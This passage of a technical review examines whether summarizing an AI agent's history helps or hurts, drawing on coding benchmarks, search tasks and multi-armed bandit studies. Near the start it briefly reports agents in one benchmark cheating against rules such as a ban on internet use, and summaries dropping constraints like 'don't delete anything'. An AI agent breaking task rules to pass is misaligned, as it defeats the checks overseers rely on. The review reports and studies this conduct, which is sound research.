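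Repeated summaries make this worse. In one benchmark, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summarizer was told to include constraints. Models differed widely, from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The missing rules don't explain why agents started to cheat, because the cheating began before the first summary.

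Even a history that keeps every user message can lack information the model needs. Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, wrote dialogues in which the assistant offers, say, a shuttle, and the user accepts that offer by its number. If the software deletes the assistant's older messages, the history still contains the number but not the offer it refers to. When Kim and Koch restored the missing offers, Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly in 42 of 64 cases, compared with 3 of 64 when the prompt was equally long but lacked them. The model needed the assistant's messages in these dialogues, but that was not true of many of the real conversations that Huang and colleagues tested.

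### Long tasks with short contexts

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest reply to the fourth view in *You don't need long context*. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six benchmarks of long tasks, including programming, web-style research and customer service. Each model worked either with its full history or with a summary that replaced the history whenever it passed a set length, between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens.

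Replacing the full history with a summary changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 points for Claude and between −3.3 and +4.4 points for GPT. For each model, accuracy fell by more than 2 points in at most 5 of 22 settings. These results are evidence against the view that summaries generally do serious damage.

Some of the settings were not very demanding tests of compression. GPT's gain of 4.4 points came on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs in real software, with the history summarized once it reached 36,000 tokens. The median full history was only 18,000 tokens, so at least half of the tasks must have ended before any summary, and chance probably explains much of the gain.

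A more extreme version avoided this problem. The model took one action, updated a short description of the state of its work, and started again with only the task and that description.

| Model and benchmark | Full history (%) | One action per context (%) | Median longest context, full history | Median longest context, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 70.2 | 32,000 | 8,000 |
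| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2 | 51.8 | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4 | 82.4 | 18,000 | 7,000 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6 | 84.3 | 17,000 | 8,000 |

GPT's loss of 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench amounts to three of the benchmark's 89 command-line tasks. If each summary did even slight damage that the agent couldn't repair, dozens in a row should have ruined these runs.

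However, the agents could recover much of the lost information because their work was stored in files. A coding agent that loses track of its changes can open the program and check. The software also gave the model the original task again after every summary, so rules in the task could not disappear. Salle and colleagues found the missing rules in a setup that did not repeat the task.

Their test scores were nevertheless mostly stable. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether a summary came at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. But on a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with summaries at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with summaries at 260,000 or more. Salle and colleagues think newer models may write better summaries or resume the task more easily afterwards, though longer training contexts could also explain the difference.

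Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks need the history. If an agent tosses a coin many times and must later report the result of a particular toss, a fixed-size summary will eventually fail. They argue the agent could keep the full record in a file and read the relevant line. That answers the coin example, but an agent will search a file only if it realizes something is missing. An agent whose summary leaves out "don't delete anything" may have no reason to look. When Salle and colleagues saved the full context to a file before each summary, scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research-paper benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

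### Gains and losses inside one score

A total can stay the same because gains and losses cancel, and Satish and colleagues found signs of this. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 53 of 100 tasks with its full history and 52 when the software cleared old tool outputs and then summarized the rest. With compression, the model solved 7 tasks it had failed with the full history and failed 8 it had solved. Some of these results would have changed even without compression. The researchers counted a task as solved if at least two of three attempts succeeded, so a task with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would get a different result in half of all repetitions. About 30 such tasks would be enough to produce all 15 changes by chance. A second set of runs with the full history would show how many changes to expect without compression.

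The effect of giving a model less history can also depend on the type of question. Kim and Koch gave Qwen2.5-14B either ten or three passages from long chat histories and asked 1,100 questions about them. The average score was 5.45 points lower with three passages than with ten. It was 7.34 points lower on questions the history could answer, but 11.36 points higher on those where the model should have said it didn't know. Kim and Koch could not confirm that the automatic scores measure correctness, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But if half the questions had been unanswerable instead of a tenth, the same effects would have produced a higher average with three passages.

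An unchanged score in the summary test is not evidence that the history was harmless, because damage from the summary could have cancelled the benefit of removing the history. An improvement is more informative. If the summary added no advice or new facts, any damage it did would have reduced the gain, so removing the history helped at least as much as the score improved.

In AppWorld, replacing the full history with a summary made the agent 22.0 points less likely to finish at the right moment, but deleting the oldest turns made it 10.6 points more likely to finish. Some of the history was getting in the way. An experimenter who tried only the summary would have missed this and seen only seemingly strong evidence for keeping everything.

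## Search tasks in which a summary replaces the history

Most summaries of an agent's work omit some information, so if the agent chooses differently when given a summary, the missing information could be the cause. A search with a fixed number of queries largely avoids this problem, because everything the model has learned fits into a short list. JafariRaviz and colleagues used such searches to test their hypothesis that the long context a model builds up may mislead it into committing to poor solutions and exploring too little.

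### A curve, a tree and a hidden formula

The model gets 48 queries in each of three tasks. Its score is the best value it finds divided by the best possible value. Each task has poor solutions that are easy to find early.

The hidden curve from the first section is the sum of eight hills. Seven are decoys, between 1 and 5 units high. The eighth is 20 units high but so narrow that it rises above the tallest decoy over only about a fortieth of the range. Even so, at least one of 48 evenly spaced queries would land there.

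The tree has 772 nodes with hidden values, and the model can query a node only if it is next to one it already knows. Six gateway nodes lead away from the start, and each splits into five unbranched chains. Three of the gateways are traps. A trap gateway is worth 2, the next six nodes add 1 each, and after that the value rises by 1 only every fourth node, for more than 30 nodes. A good gateway is worth only 1, but every node after it adds 4, so its chains reach the maximum of 45 at the twelfth node. The traps are worth more only at the gateway, since the second node is worth 3 in a trap and 5 in a good chain. A player who queried all six gateways and one node behind each could tell the traps from the good gateways after 12 queries, and could reach the maximum with 10 more.

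In the third task, the model sets 15 variables to true or false and is told only how many of 120 hidden conditions its setting satisfies. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition, which requires four particular variables to have particular values. Those variables appear in no other condition, so changing them doesn't affect the count until all four are right. Changing one variable at a time is therefore a poor way to find the right values. A random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, and at least one of 48 random settings would do so about 95% of the time.

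### Scores against a few lines of code

JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with simple programs that were given the rules of each task but not the answers. The curve program is the one described in the first section. The tree program picks nodes at random but favours those that follow a high value. The formula program tries 24 random settings, then changes one variable at a time in the best setting so far. The table gives average scores with 48 queries and the full history.

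| Player | Curve | Tree | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano with reasoning | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
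| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Every model did worse than the simple program on every task. GPT-5 came closest to the program on the formula task. On the tree task it scored far below Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, possibly because comparing the six gateways and choosing the highest leads into a trap.

Reasoning had no consistent effect. GPT-5 ran only with minimal reasoning, so its scores probably understate what it could do, and current models are much stronger. In a different setting, *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* found that the best models were close to optimally efficient at choosing informative actions when a hidden reward followed a simple rule. Recent models and those that reason did especially well.

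Extra queries hardly helped Qwen2.5-7B on the tree task, where it scored 0.71 with 36 queries, 0.71 with 48 and 0.72 with 60. In almost all the plotted runs, it went to the bottom of any branch it entered. On the formula task, it often changed just one variable at a time, and in some runs it found a good setting and then kept submitting it until it ran out of queries.

### The hand-off notes

In the summary test, a program replaces the model's transcript with a note after every 48/*s* queries, or every 12 queries when *s* = 4. A note after the last query would come too late to matter, so with *s* = 6 the model gets five useful notes.

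The notes follow a fixed template, which a program can fill in without summarizing errors. All three templates tell the model that it is a new agent, taking over from one that "was terminated". The rest depends on the task:

- For the curve, the note has the sorted points, the marked gaps and the question about being stuck that the first section described. It also tells the model to make a fresh plan.
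- For the tree, it lists every query in order, the best node so far and the nodes available next, grouped by their distance from the start. It also warns the model not to continue the last path blindly.
- For the formula, it lists every setting tried and its score, the best setting so far, and the variables that have rarely been true or rarely been false.

Qwen2.5-7B was the only model in this test, with 50 runs per setting. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

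| Condition | Curve | Tree | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.33 ± 0.05 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.45 ± 0.04 |
| *s* = 2 | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.04 |
| *s* = 3 | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.04 |
| *s* = 4 | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.04 |
| *s* = 6 | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.04 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The score rose in all 12 comparisons, and the largest gains are far too big to be due to chance. On the curve, a run that finds only the tallest decoy scores about 0.24, so an average of 0.33 means that most runs missed the peak, and an average of 0.62 means that roughly half found it.

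To compare the tasks, we can divide each gain by the distance between the full-history score and the simple program's score:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with summaries} - \text{score with full history}}{\text{program's score} - \text{score with full history}}.$$

For the curve, the share of the gap closed is (0.62 − 0.33) / (0.97 − 0.33), or about 45%. The best results on the tree and the formula close about 44% and 54%, respectively.

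These shares are somewhat inflated because they use the best value of *s* for each task, chosen after seeing the results. With *s* = 4 throughout, the share for the curve falls to 30% and the other two stay the same. JafariRaviz and colleagues also generated 50 more versions of each task and ran Qwen2.5-7B 50 times on each. On these versions, *s* = 4 closed 25% of the gap on the curve, 58% on the tree and 43% on the formula. The benefit therefore extends beyond the original curve and tree, though all of this evidence comes from one small model.

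### Commitment after six queries

The hypothesis is that a long context causes the failure, but the model settled into a local search while its context was still short. In the failed run on the curve, the queries clustered from the seventh onward. JafariRaviz and colleagues plotted 18 more runs with much the same pattern, and in runs with 36 queries the model typically began to refine a hill before the tenth query. At about 100 tokens per query, the transcript held fewer than 1,000 tokens by then. On the tree, the model usually moved to a neighbouring node from the start.

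Even so, the context might prolong a commitment that it didn't cause. Every query near a hill adds a line about that hill to the transcript, which could make the next query more likely to land there. The curve results fit this idea, since the score was highest with *s* = 6, when the first note came after 8 queries instead of 24. But they fit equally well if the model simply benefits from being told about the gaps early and often.

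The gaps given in the note are a strong hint on this task. A player who always queried the middle of the largest gap would try 5, then 2.5 and 7.5, and would reach 1.25 within seven queries. The peak is at 1.3, and the curve at 1.25 is more than three times as high as the tallest decoy. A model with the full history could work out the gaps, but it would first have to sort decimals scattered over dozens of messages, which the note makes unnecessary.

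The notes also keep the results but drop the short reason the model wrote for each query. If those reasons had kept the model attached to a hill, the second view would explain the gain, and context length would have little to do with it. Telling the model that another agent made the earlier queries might also help, although Xiao and Yu found no detectable effect when they attributed a failed search to another assistant.

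In the formula task, the note contains no question about being stuck and no instruction to change course, yet replacing the history with it closed a larger share of the gap than in any other task. Explicit advice therefore can't be the whole explanation. The note does offer some guidance, though, because its counts of rarely used values point to settings the model has neglected.

### Several short runs without notes

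JafariRaviz and colleagues also tried splitting the 48 queries among two, three or four separate runs and keeping the best result. The runs shared no information, so this method needs no summary. Qwen2.5-7B's best scores were 0.74 on the curve, 0.96 on the tree and 0.63 on the formula. The first two are higher than its best scores with notes, and the third is about the same.

In principle, splitting the queries can't beat the best possible single run, because one long run could query every point that four short runs query and find the same best value. This also holds on the tree, where the model can query only neighbours of known nodes. The nodes each short run visits are connected to the start, so one run could visit them all. A single run can also use all earlier results to choose later queries, which separate runs can't do.

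The gain therefore means that Qwen2.5-7B used 48 queries less well than it would have if its history had been erased at regular intervals. This is strong evidence that the model searched poorly. On the tree, though, the results fit a much simpler explanation than harm from the model's memory of the search.

Suppose the model picks one of the six gateways at random and follows a chain until the chain or the budget runs out. Half the time it enters a good chain, and 12 queries are enough to reach the maximum. Otherwise it enters a trap, where 12 queries find a best value of 9, or 0.2 of the maximum. All four runs enter traps only once in 16 times, so the expected best score is 15/16 × 1 + 1/16 × 0.2 = 0.95. The same calculation for the other ways of splitting the budget comes close to the measured scores:

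| Runs and queries per run | Calculated score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 48 | 0.68 to 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 2 runs of 24 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 3 runs of 16 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 4 runs of 12 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 4 runs of 9 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The range for the single run depends on how the model uses the seven queries left after it reaches the end of a trap. In the last row, nine queries are too few to reach the end of a good chain, so the gain almost disappears. The same thing happened on a tree with good chains of 16 nodes, where three runs of 16 queries scored 0.92 but four runs of 12 scored 0.69, barely above the single run's 0.67.

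This rule needs no long context, because almost every step depends only on the last node queried. Splitting the budget helps because a wrong first choice wastes 12 queries instead of 41. The close fit shows that a fixed tendency to go downwards could produce the whole gain, even if transcript length had no effect on the model, but it doesn't prove that the model follows such a rule.

The mathematics in the paper leads to a similar conclusion for searches in general. If *q*(*x*) is the chance of success with a budget of *x*, splitting it into *p* runs helps when

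$$1 - \bigl(1 - q(x/p)\bigr)^p > q(x).$$

Suppose the full budget succeeds 20% of the time and the chance of success grows with the square root of the budget. Half the budget then succeeds 14.1% of the time, and at least one of two such runs succeeds 1 − 0.859² = 26% of the time. Splitting the budget helps whenever success is rare and extra queries bring diminishing returns, whether those come from a misleading context, a poor search strategy or something else.

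The benefit was also less general than the paper's claim of improvement across all models and tasks. Four runs raised GPT-5's score on the tree from 0.63 to 0.94. Its score went from 0.72 to 0.75 on the curve and from 0.78 to 0.76 on the formula, and both changes were well within the margin of error.

The comparison between short runs and notes is more informative. With *s* = 4, the model never reads more than 12 queries' worth of transcript, just as in four separate runs. The difference is that it also gets a note with all the earlier results and some guidance. These are Qwen2.5-7B's scores on the 50 additional versions of each task:

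| Method | Curve | Tree | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run with the full history | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| One run with a note every 12 queries | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Four runs of 12 queries, no notes | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Simple program | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The model did no better with the notes than with no memory of the earlier queries. Either it made little use of the notes, or their benefits and drawbacks cancelled out. For example, a note could keep the model from repeating queries but also draw it back to the best point so far.

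On the original tree, the notes apparently didn't always break the model's commitment to a gateway. If each note had led the model to make a new, independent choice, it should have scored about 0.95 over four stretches of 12 queries, as it did over the four separate runs. With the notes it scored 0.82, about what two independent choices would give.

The table gives the context hypothesis some support, because both successful methods remove the transcript. But both also interrupt the model's search and let it start somewhere else. A length-matched control would be difficult here, because replacing the transcript with neutral filler would also interrupt the search.

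### Notes alongside the full history

JafariRaviz and colleagues never gave the model their notes alongside the transcript. Two other studies added notes without removing the history, which made the context longer.

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that moved one cell at a time through an unfamiliar map to find hidden items and activate them in the right order. In one version, a program added a structured summary to every new message, listing the cells the agent had visited, the reachable cells it had not, the obstacles, and the items that were ready to activate. The agent could have worked all of this out from earlier messages.

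| Model | Success without the summary (%) | Success with the summary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9 | 88.9 |

Each figure comes from only 27 attempts, but the gains of 30 and 37 points are large. Shortening the context can't explain them, so organizing the facts and listing the untried options can be enough to improve a search. Park and colleagues also tested advice without a summary. A short instruction to prioritize exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80%. An instruction to prioritize known targets lowered it to 50%. The advice in the hand-off notes for the curve and the tree could plausibly have a similar effect.

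Some models need neither intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 100% success rate in the main experiment, so any harm from their growing histories was too small to stop them from finishing the maps.

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) separated the organized facts from the untried options. Their agents searched 160,000 candidates in a simulated laboratory, with 60 measurements spread over 15 rounds. Each measurement was noisy, so an agent could reasonably test a promising candidate again, but every repeat left one fewer measurement for new candidates.

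On the main, artificially generated set of candidates, two simple programs used 24% and 38% of their measurements on candidates they had already measured. The share was 75% for Claude Opus 4.7, 91% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 94% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every round, these models read a new prompt that listed past orders and results but not their own earlier reasoning. Their frequent repeats therefore count against the idea that a model sticks to an option because it rereads its own arguments for it, at least in this task.

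The researchers then gave these models three kinds of help, one at a time. The first was a ledger with each candidate's number of readings, their average and its standard error. The second was a note on how a candidate's value depends on its parts and why candidates similar to a working one are more likely to work. The third was a list of ten untried candidates similar to the best so far. The table shows the change in the share of repeats, in percentage points.

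| Model | Ledger of results | Note on how values arise | List of untried candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +4.4 | −4.7 | −18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.9 | −0.5 | −26.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −31.4 |

The ledger is like the sorted results in the hand-off notes, and the list of candidates is like the gaps on the curve and the available nodes on the tree. If the comparison holds, the model in the summary test gained more from seeing what it had not tried than from seeing its results sorted.

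However, finding something new to try was much harder in the laboratory than on the curve, so a list of suggestions was more useful there. Any number between 0 and 10 is a valid query on the curve, whereas 93% of the laboratory candidates don't work, and the program rejected orders for them. A simple statistical model also ranked the suggestions, so it did part of the search itself.

When the models tried almost nothing new, the list greatly reduced repeats and greatly improved the result. On data from a real protein, without the list, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tested 3.9. With the list, the true value of their final choices rose by more than 3 units, on a scale where the best candidate has a value of 8.76.

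Two other models in the study didn't have this problem. In the main task, GPT-6.1 Sol spent 44% of its measurements on repeats, slightly more than the simple programs did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro spent only 14%. On the protein data, the list of candidates changed either model's share of repeats by at most 4 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few measurements in the main task and often chose a winner after a single lucky reading. A summary that highlights untried options could make such a model's decisions worse.

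## Choice tasks in which the summary loses nothing

The hand-off notes in the search tasks kept every result but dropped the model's reasons and pointed to what it had not tried. In a simpler task, a few numbers can replace the whole history without losing anything relevant, which makes the test cleaner.

The task is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. In the most common version, each option pays 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Choosing the option with the best record so far is called exploitation, and choosing another one to learn more about it is called exploration.

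Regret, which the first section defined turn by turn, can also be added up by option:

$$R_T = \sum_{a} (\mu^* - \mu_a)\, N_a(T),$$

where $N_a(T)$ is the number of times the player chose option $a$ in $T$ rounds. Suppose one button pays 60% of the time and four others pay 40%. A player who settles on a wrong button at the start has a regret of 20 after 100 rounds. A player who picks at random has a regret of only 16, so early commitment can be worse than not learning at all.

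### Two numbers for each option

A sufficient statistic is a summary of some data that contains everything the data reveal about an unknown quantity. If an option pays with probability $p$, the chance of a win, a loss and a win is $p(1-p)p$, and any other order of two wins and a loss has the same chance. For a whole history with $w_a$ wins in $n_a$ tries of each option, the part that depends on the unknown probabilities is

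$$\prod_a p_a^{\,w_a} (1-p_a)^{\,n_a - w_a}.$$

When each try either wins or loses, a summary that gives the number of tries and the average reward for each option keeps everything the history shows about the payoffs. The player's choices carry no extra information about the payoffs, because the player made them knowing only the earlier results. Harris and Slivkins (2025) note in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* that this reduces a history with $K$ options to $2K$ numbers. With five options, the summary has ten numbers, whether the player has made 50 choices or 5,000.

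The summary loses nothing only if the probabilities stay fixed. If they drift, recent results matter more, so the order of results becomes informative. If payoffs depend on circumstances, such as which customer is looking at an advert, there may be no short summary that keeps everything.

Suppose option A has won 7 times in 12 tries and option B once in 3. A has the better average, but three tries say little about B. The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

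$$\text{score}_a = \frac{w_a}{n_a} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $t$ is the number of choices so far, here 15.

| | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, 7 wins in 12 tries | 0.583 | 0.672 | 1.255 |
| Option B, 1 win in 3 tries | 0.333 | 1.344 | 1.677 |

The rule chooses B. If B then loses twice, its score drops just below A's and the rule goes back to A, so checking B takes only two rounds. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) restates a 2002 proof that UCB's total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

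Thompson sampling, another good method, draws a plausible payoff rate for each option based on the results so far and picks the option with the highest draw. If it started with no preference among the options, it would choose B only about 24% of the time here. A single choice of A is therefore not a mistake, but never returning to B might be, so researchers have to judge whole runs.

An ideal player would do equally well with the list of results or the summary. If a language model does better with the summary, the list must have been harder for it to use. The summary is shorter, has the arithmetic already done, and leaves out the order of the model's choices. It can also make untried options easier to notice.

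### GPT-4 and five buttons

In the best-known comparison, *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave the five-button problem above to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old models. They combined five either-or choices into 32 prompt designs. For example, a prompt could list every past round or give each button's number of tries and average reward, and it could include a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation.

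They mainly counted runs in which the model never chose the best button in the second half. These are some of the GPT-4 results for 100 rounds, with ten runs per prompt and 1,000 per program:

| Player | Runs without the best button in the second half | Rounds in which it chose the best average so far |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full list | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, full list and reasoning | 50% | 78% |
| GPT-4, summary | 60% | 99% |
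| GPT-4, summary, hint and reasoning | 30% | 93% |
| The same, with a reminder to reason | 0% | 69% |
| Program that always picks the best average | 48% | 100% |
| UCB | 2% | 76% |

Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when its prompt included the summary, the hint and the reminder to reason step by step. With two other prompts, it avoided abandoning the best button but spread its choices almost evenly and never narrowed them down.

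The third row is the most informative for the dispute about context. Given only a summary, which made the averages easy to compare, GPT-4 picked the button with the best average so far in almost every round, and it abandoned the button that was actually best about as often as before. So its failure to explore didn't depend on having to read a long list.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested the successful prompt with the full list in place of the summary. Over 200 rounds, 12% of the runs abandoned the best button, compared with 3% with the summary. With 40 runs each, that is about five runs against one, and chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in five. The median reward was higher with the list. The researchers reasonably give more weight to the runs that abandoned the best button, since a player who never tries it again can't discover the mistake. Still, this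 is weak evidence that the summary was essential.

### Arithmetic and the record of past choices

In a smaller test in the same study, Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 histories of 30 rounds in which programs had made all the choices, and asked it for one more. GPT-3.5 chose the button with the best average in 34% to 50% of cases when it read the list of rounds, and in 82% to 94% when it read the summary. The model had made none of the earlier choices, so attachment to its own decisions can't explain the gap. Thirty short lines are also not much text, so the difficulty was more likely in working out five averages from a mixed list.

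Harris and Slivkins tested that obstacle in a task that required no exploration. They gave models a list of results for five options and asked which option had the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to do worse as the list grew and as the top two averages got closer. A longer list means both more text and more arithmetic, so this test doesn't show which of the two caused the decline. GPT-5-mini was right every time, at every list length tested. For a model like that, calculating the averages in advance should make no difference on problems of this size.

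The record of past choices can also affect a model, apart from what it reveals about rewards. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, inserted up to 100 repetitions of one choice into the history of a task with ten options. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, chose the most frequent option 96% of the time, even when that option had a low reward. The 27B version did so 14% of the time. It mostly chose the option with the best reward seen so far, so it also explored too little.

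Current models still react to such a record, though not always by repeating themselves. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models had to make ten choices in a row at prescribed probabilities, with or without a list of their earlier choices. When the target was 50%, Gemma 4 picked the named action 74% of the time without the list and 50% with it. But Gemma 4 and four other models reached their shares with the list largely by alternating. They switched actions between consecutive choices 80% to 99% of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch half the time.

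Hiding the order would prevent strict alternation, because the prompt would no longer show which choice the model made last. It is unclear whether that would improve decisions in a bandit task. None of these comparisons includes a shuffled version of the full list, which would remove the order but keep the length and the need for arithmetic.

### Sixteen bandits and a ready-made score

*EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 16 bandit tasks with 30 runs each. Besides the list and the summary, it tested a third prompt that gave the two parts of each option's UCB score, so the model only had to add them and pick the option with the highest total. The table shows each player's win rate, the share of its comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned significantly more.

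| Model | Full list | Summary | Parts of the UCB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 7.6% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 10.5% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.7% | 34.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

UCB won 90.6% of its comparisons. The summary helped three of the four models but halved the win rate of the fourth, Gemma 9B, even though it contained everything an ideal player would need. All four models are old, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current models.

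The last column shows that no model did better with the ready-made parts than with the plain summary, although these models could surely add two numbers for each of a few options. Arithmetic therefore seems unlikely to have been the main problem. The models apparently did not apply the rule consistently, even when almost all the calculation had been done for them.

Prompt length can't explain the remaining failures either, because a summary has one line per option and stays about the same size however long the game lasts. In tasks with win-or-lose payoffs, Gemini 1.5 Flash with a summary had picked the best option 9.3% of the time by round 100 and only 10.7% by round 1,000, even though the estimates in the summary had become more accurate. Over the same rounds, UCB's share rose from 32.7% to 65.0%.

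A model can also be trained to use the full list. When Nie and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on UCB's choices, its win rate with the full list rose to 65.6%, higher than Pro's with a summary. A model trained and tested with a condensed record reached only 28.3%. The untrained model's difficulty with the list therefore came at least partly from how it made decisions.

### Misleading names after nine results

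The most recent direct comparison, *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), uses very short histories. It gave models three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25 and changed only the options' names. Some names were random characters. Others suggested a value, such as "Highest Reward" and "Lowest Reward", or "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" in a farming version. In the misleading condition, the best and worst options swapped names.

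Each run had ten choices, so the model never had more than nine earlier results to read. The main experiments used a summary and noiseless payoffs, so a single try revealed an option's exact value. Trying each option once and then staying with the best gives a regret of 75 out of a possible 500, or 0.15, which is what UCB scored.

In the abstract version with rank names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.00 when the names were helpful and 0.79 when they were misleading. OLMo-3.1 32B reached 1.00 in a clothing version with misleading ranks, so it chose the worst item every time in all ten runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly stayed near 0.15, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the names of clothes suited the wrong weather. The prompts in all these cases contained a three-line summary.

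Regret also depended on the sign of the payoffs. In the farming version with misleading ranks, OLMo's regret was 0.91 with positive payoffs and 0.42 with payoffs of −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the options were the same, but the model more often tried another option after a negative first result than after a positive one.

Austin and colleagues compared the summary with the full list only for Qwen3-32B, and only in the abstract and farming versions. Lower regret is better:

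| Names | Abstract, full list | Abstract, summary | Farm, full list | Farm, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks, helpful | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Ranks, misleading | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Types of land, helpful | not used | not used | missing | 0.10 |
| Types of land, misleading | not used | not used | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Praise and criticism, helpful | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Praise and criticism, misleading | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
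| Random characters | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

The summary led to lower regret in nine of the eleven complete comparisons, with one tie and one small reversal. With ten runs per condition, many of these differences could be noise. For helpful praise words in the abstract version with a summary, this table has 0.27 but the study's main results have 0.09, although the set-up seems to be the same. However, all five differences larger than 0.2 favor the summary.

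A nine-line list is too short for length to be a convincing cause. Arithmetic isn't a convincing cause either, since most of the summary figures match the noise-free results, where each option pays the same amount every time. Strictly speaking, the summary even loses some information here, because an average doesn't show that the payoffs never vary.

A likelier reason is that the summary has a line for every option, with a count of zero for any the model has not tried. In the abstract version with random names, Qwen tried an average of 2.2 of the three options when it read the list and all three when it read the summary. Leaving out the order of choices could also have contributed. Qwen's reasoning was limited to 150 tokens, so a model allowed to reason for longer might gain less from the summary.

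### A few words in the instructions

Small changes to the instructions can affect exploration even when the history keeps the same form. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 bandit tasks with three or five options and a full list of past results. One prompt told the model to maximize reward by "pulling the arm" most likely to succeed, and the other by "finding out" which arm that was.

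With the first wording, models often committed early to a poor option. The second clearly improved exploration, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four models. The two prompts differ by only a few words, so they were about equally long. With two options, GPT-4 did about as well as the standard programs when the success rates were at least 0.4 apart, but struggled when they were 0.2 apart. Wording may therefore lead a model to explore more without making it better at distinguishing options with similar success rates.

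Austin and colleagues found something similar with a newer model and a summary. A warning about misleading names plus the instruction "Make sure to explore" cut Qwen's regret with misleading ranks in the abstract version from 0.79 to 0.25. With helpful ranks, the same words raised regret from 0.00 to 0.17, because the model now tried options it had been right to ignore.

More elaborate advice can lower a model's performance. In another of Sasso and colleagues' tests, a model had to find a hidden reward on a five-by-five grid. Asking for a plan before each move raised GPT-4's success rate from 70% to 84% but lowered Gemini 1.0's from 68% to 27%. The software also added each plan to the model's memory, so Gemini's drop may have come from the request to plan or from rereading its plans.

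### Commitment within ten rounds

As in the search tasks, models in bandits often commit to an option before the history is long enough for its length to plausibly explain the choice. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two other agents should handle each of 50 tasks. They typically settled on one within the first few rounds and kept it, and in many runs it was the worse one. Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models ten options. The larger models tried 6.5 on average and the smallest tried 4, with hardly any new ones after the tenth round. At perhaps 15 tokens per line, ten rounds come to 150 tokens. Du and colleagues measured a clear loss in Llama only with at least 25 times that amount of masked filler.

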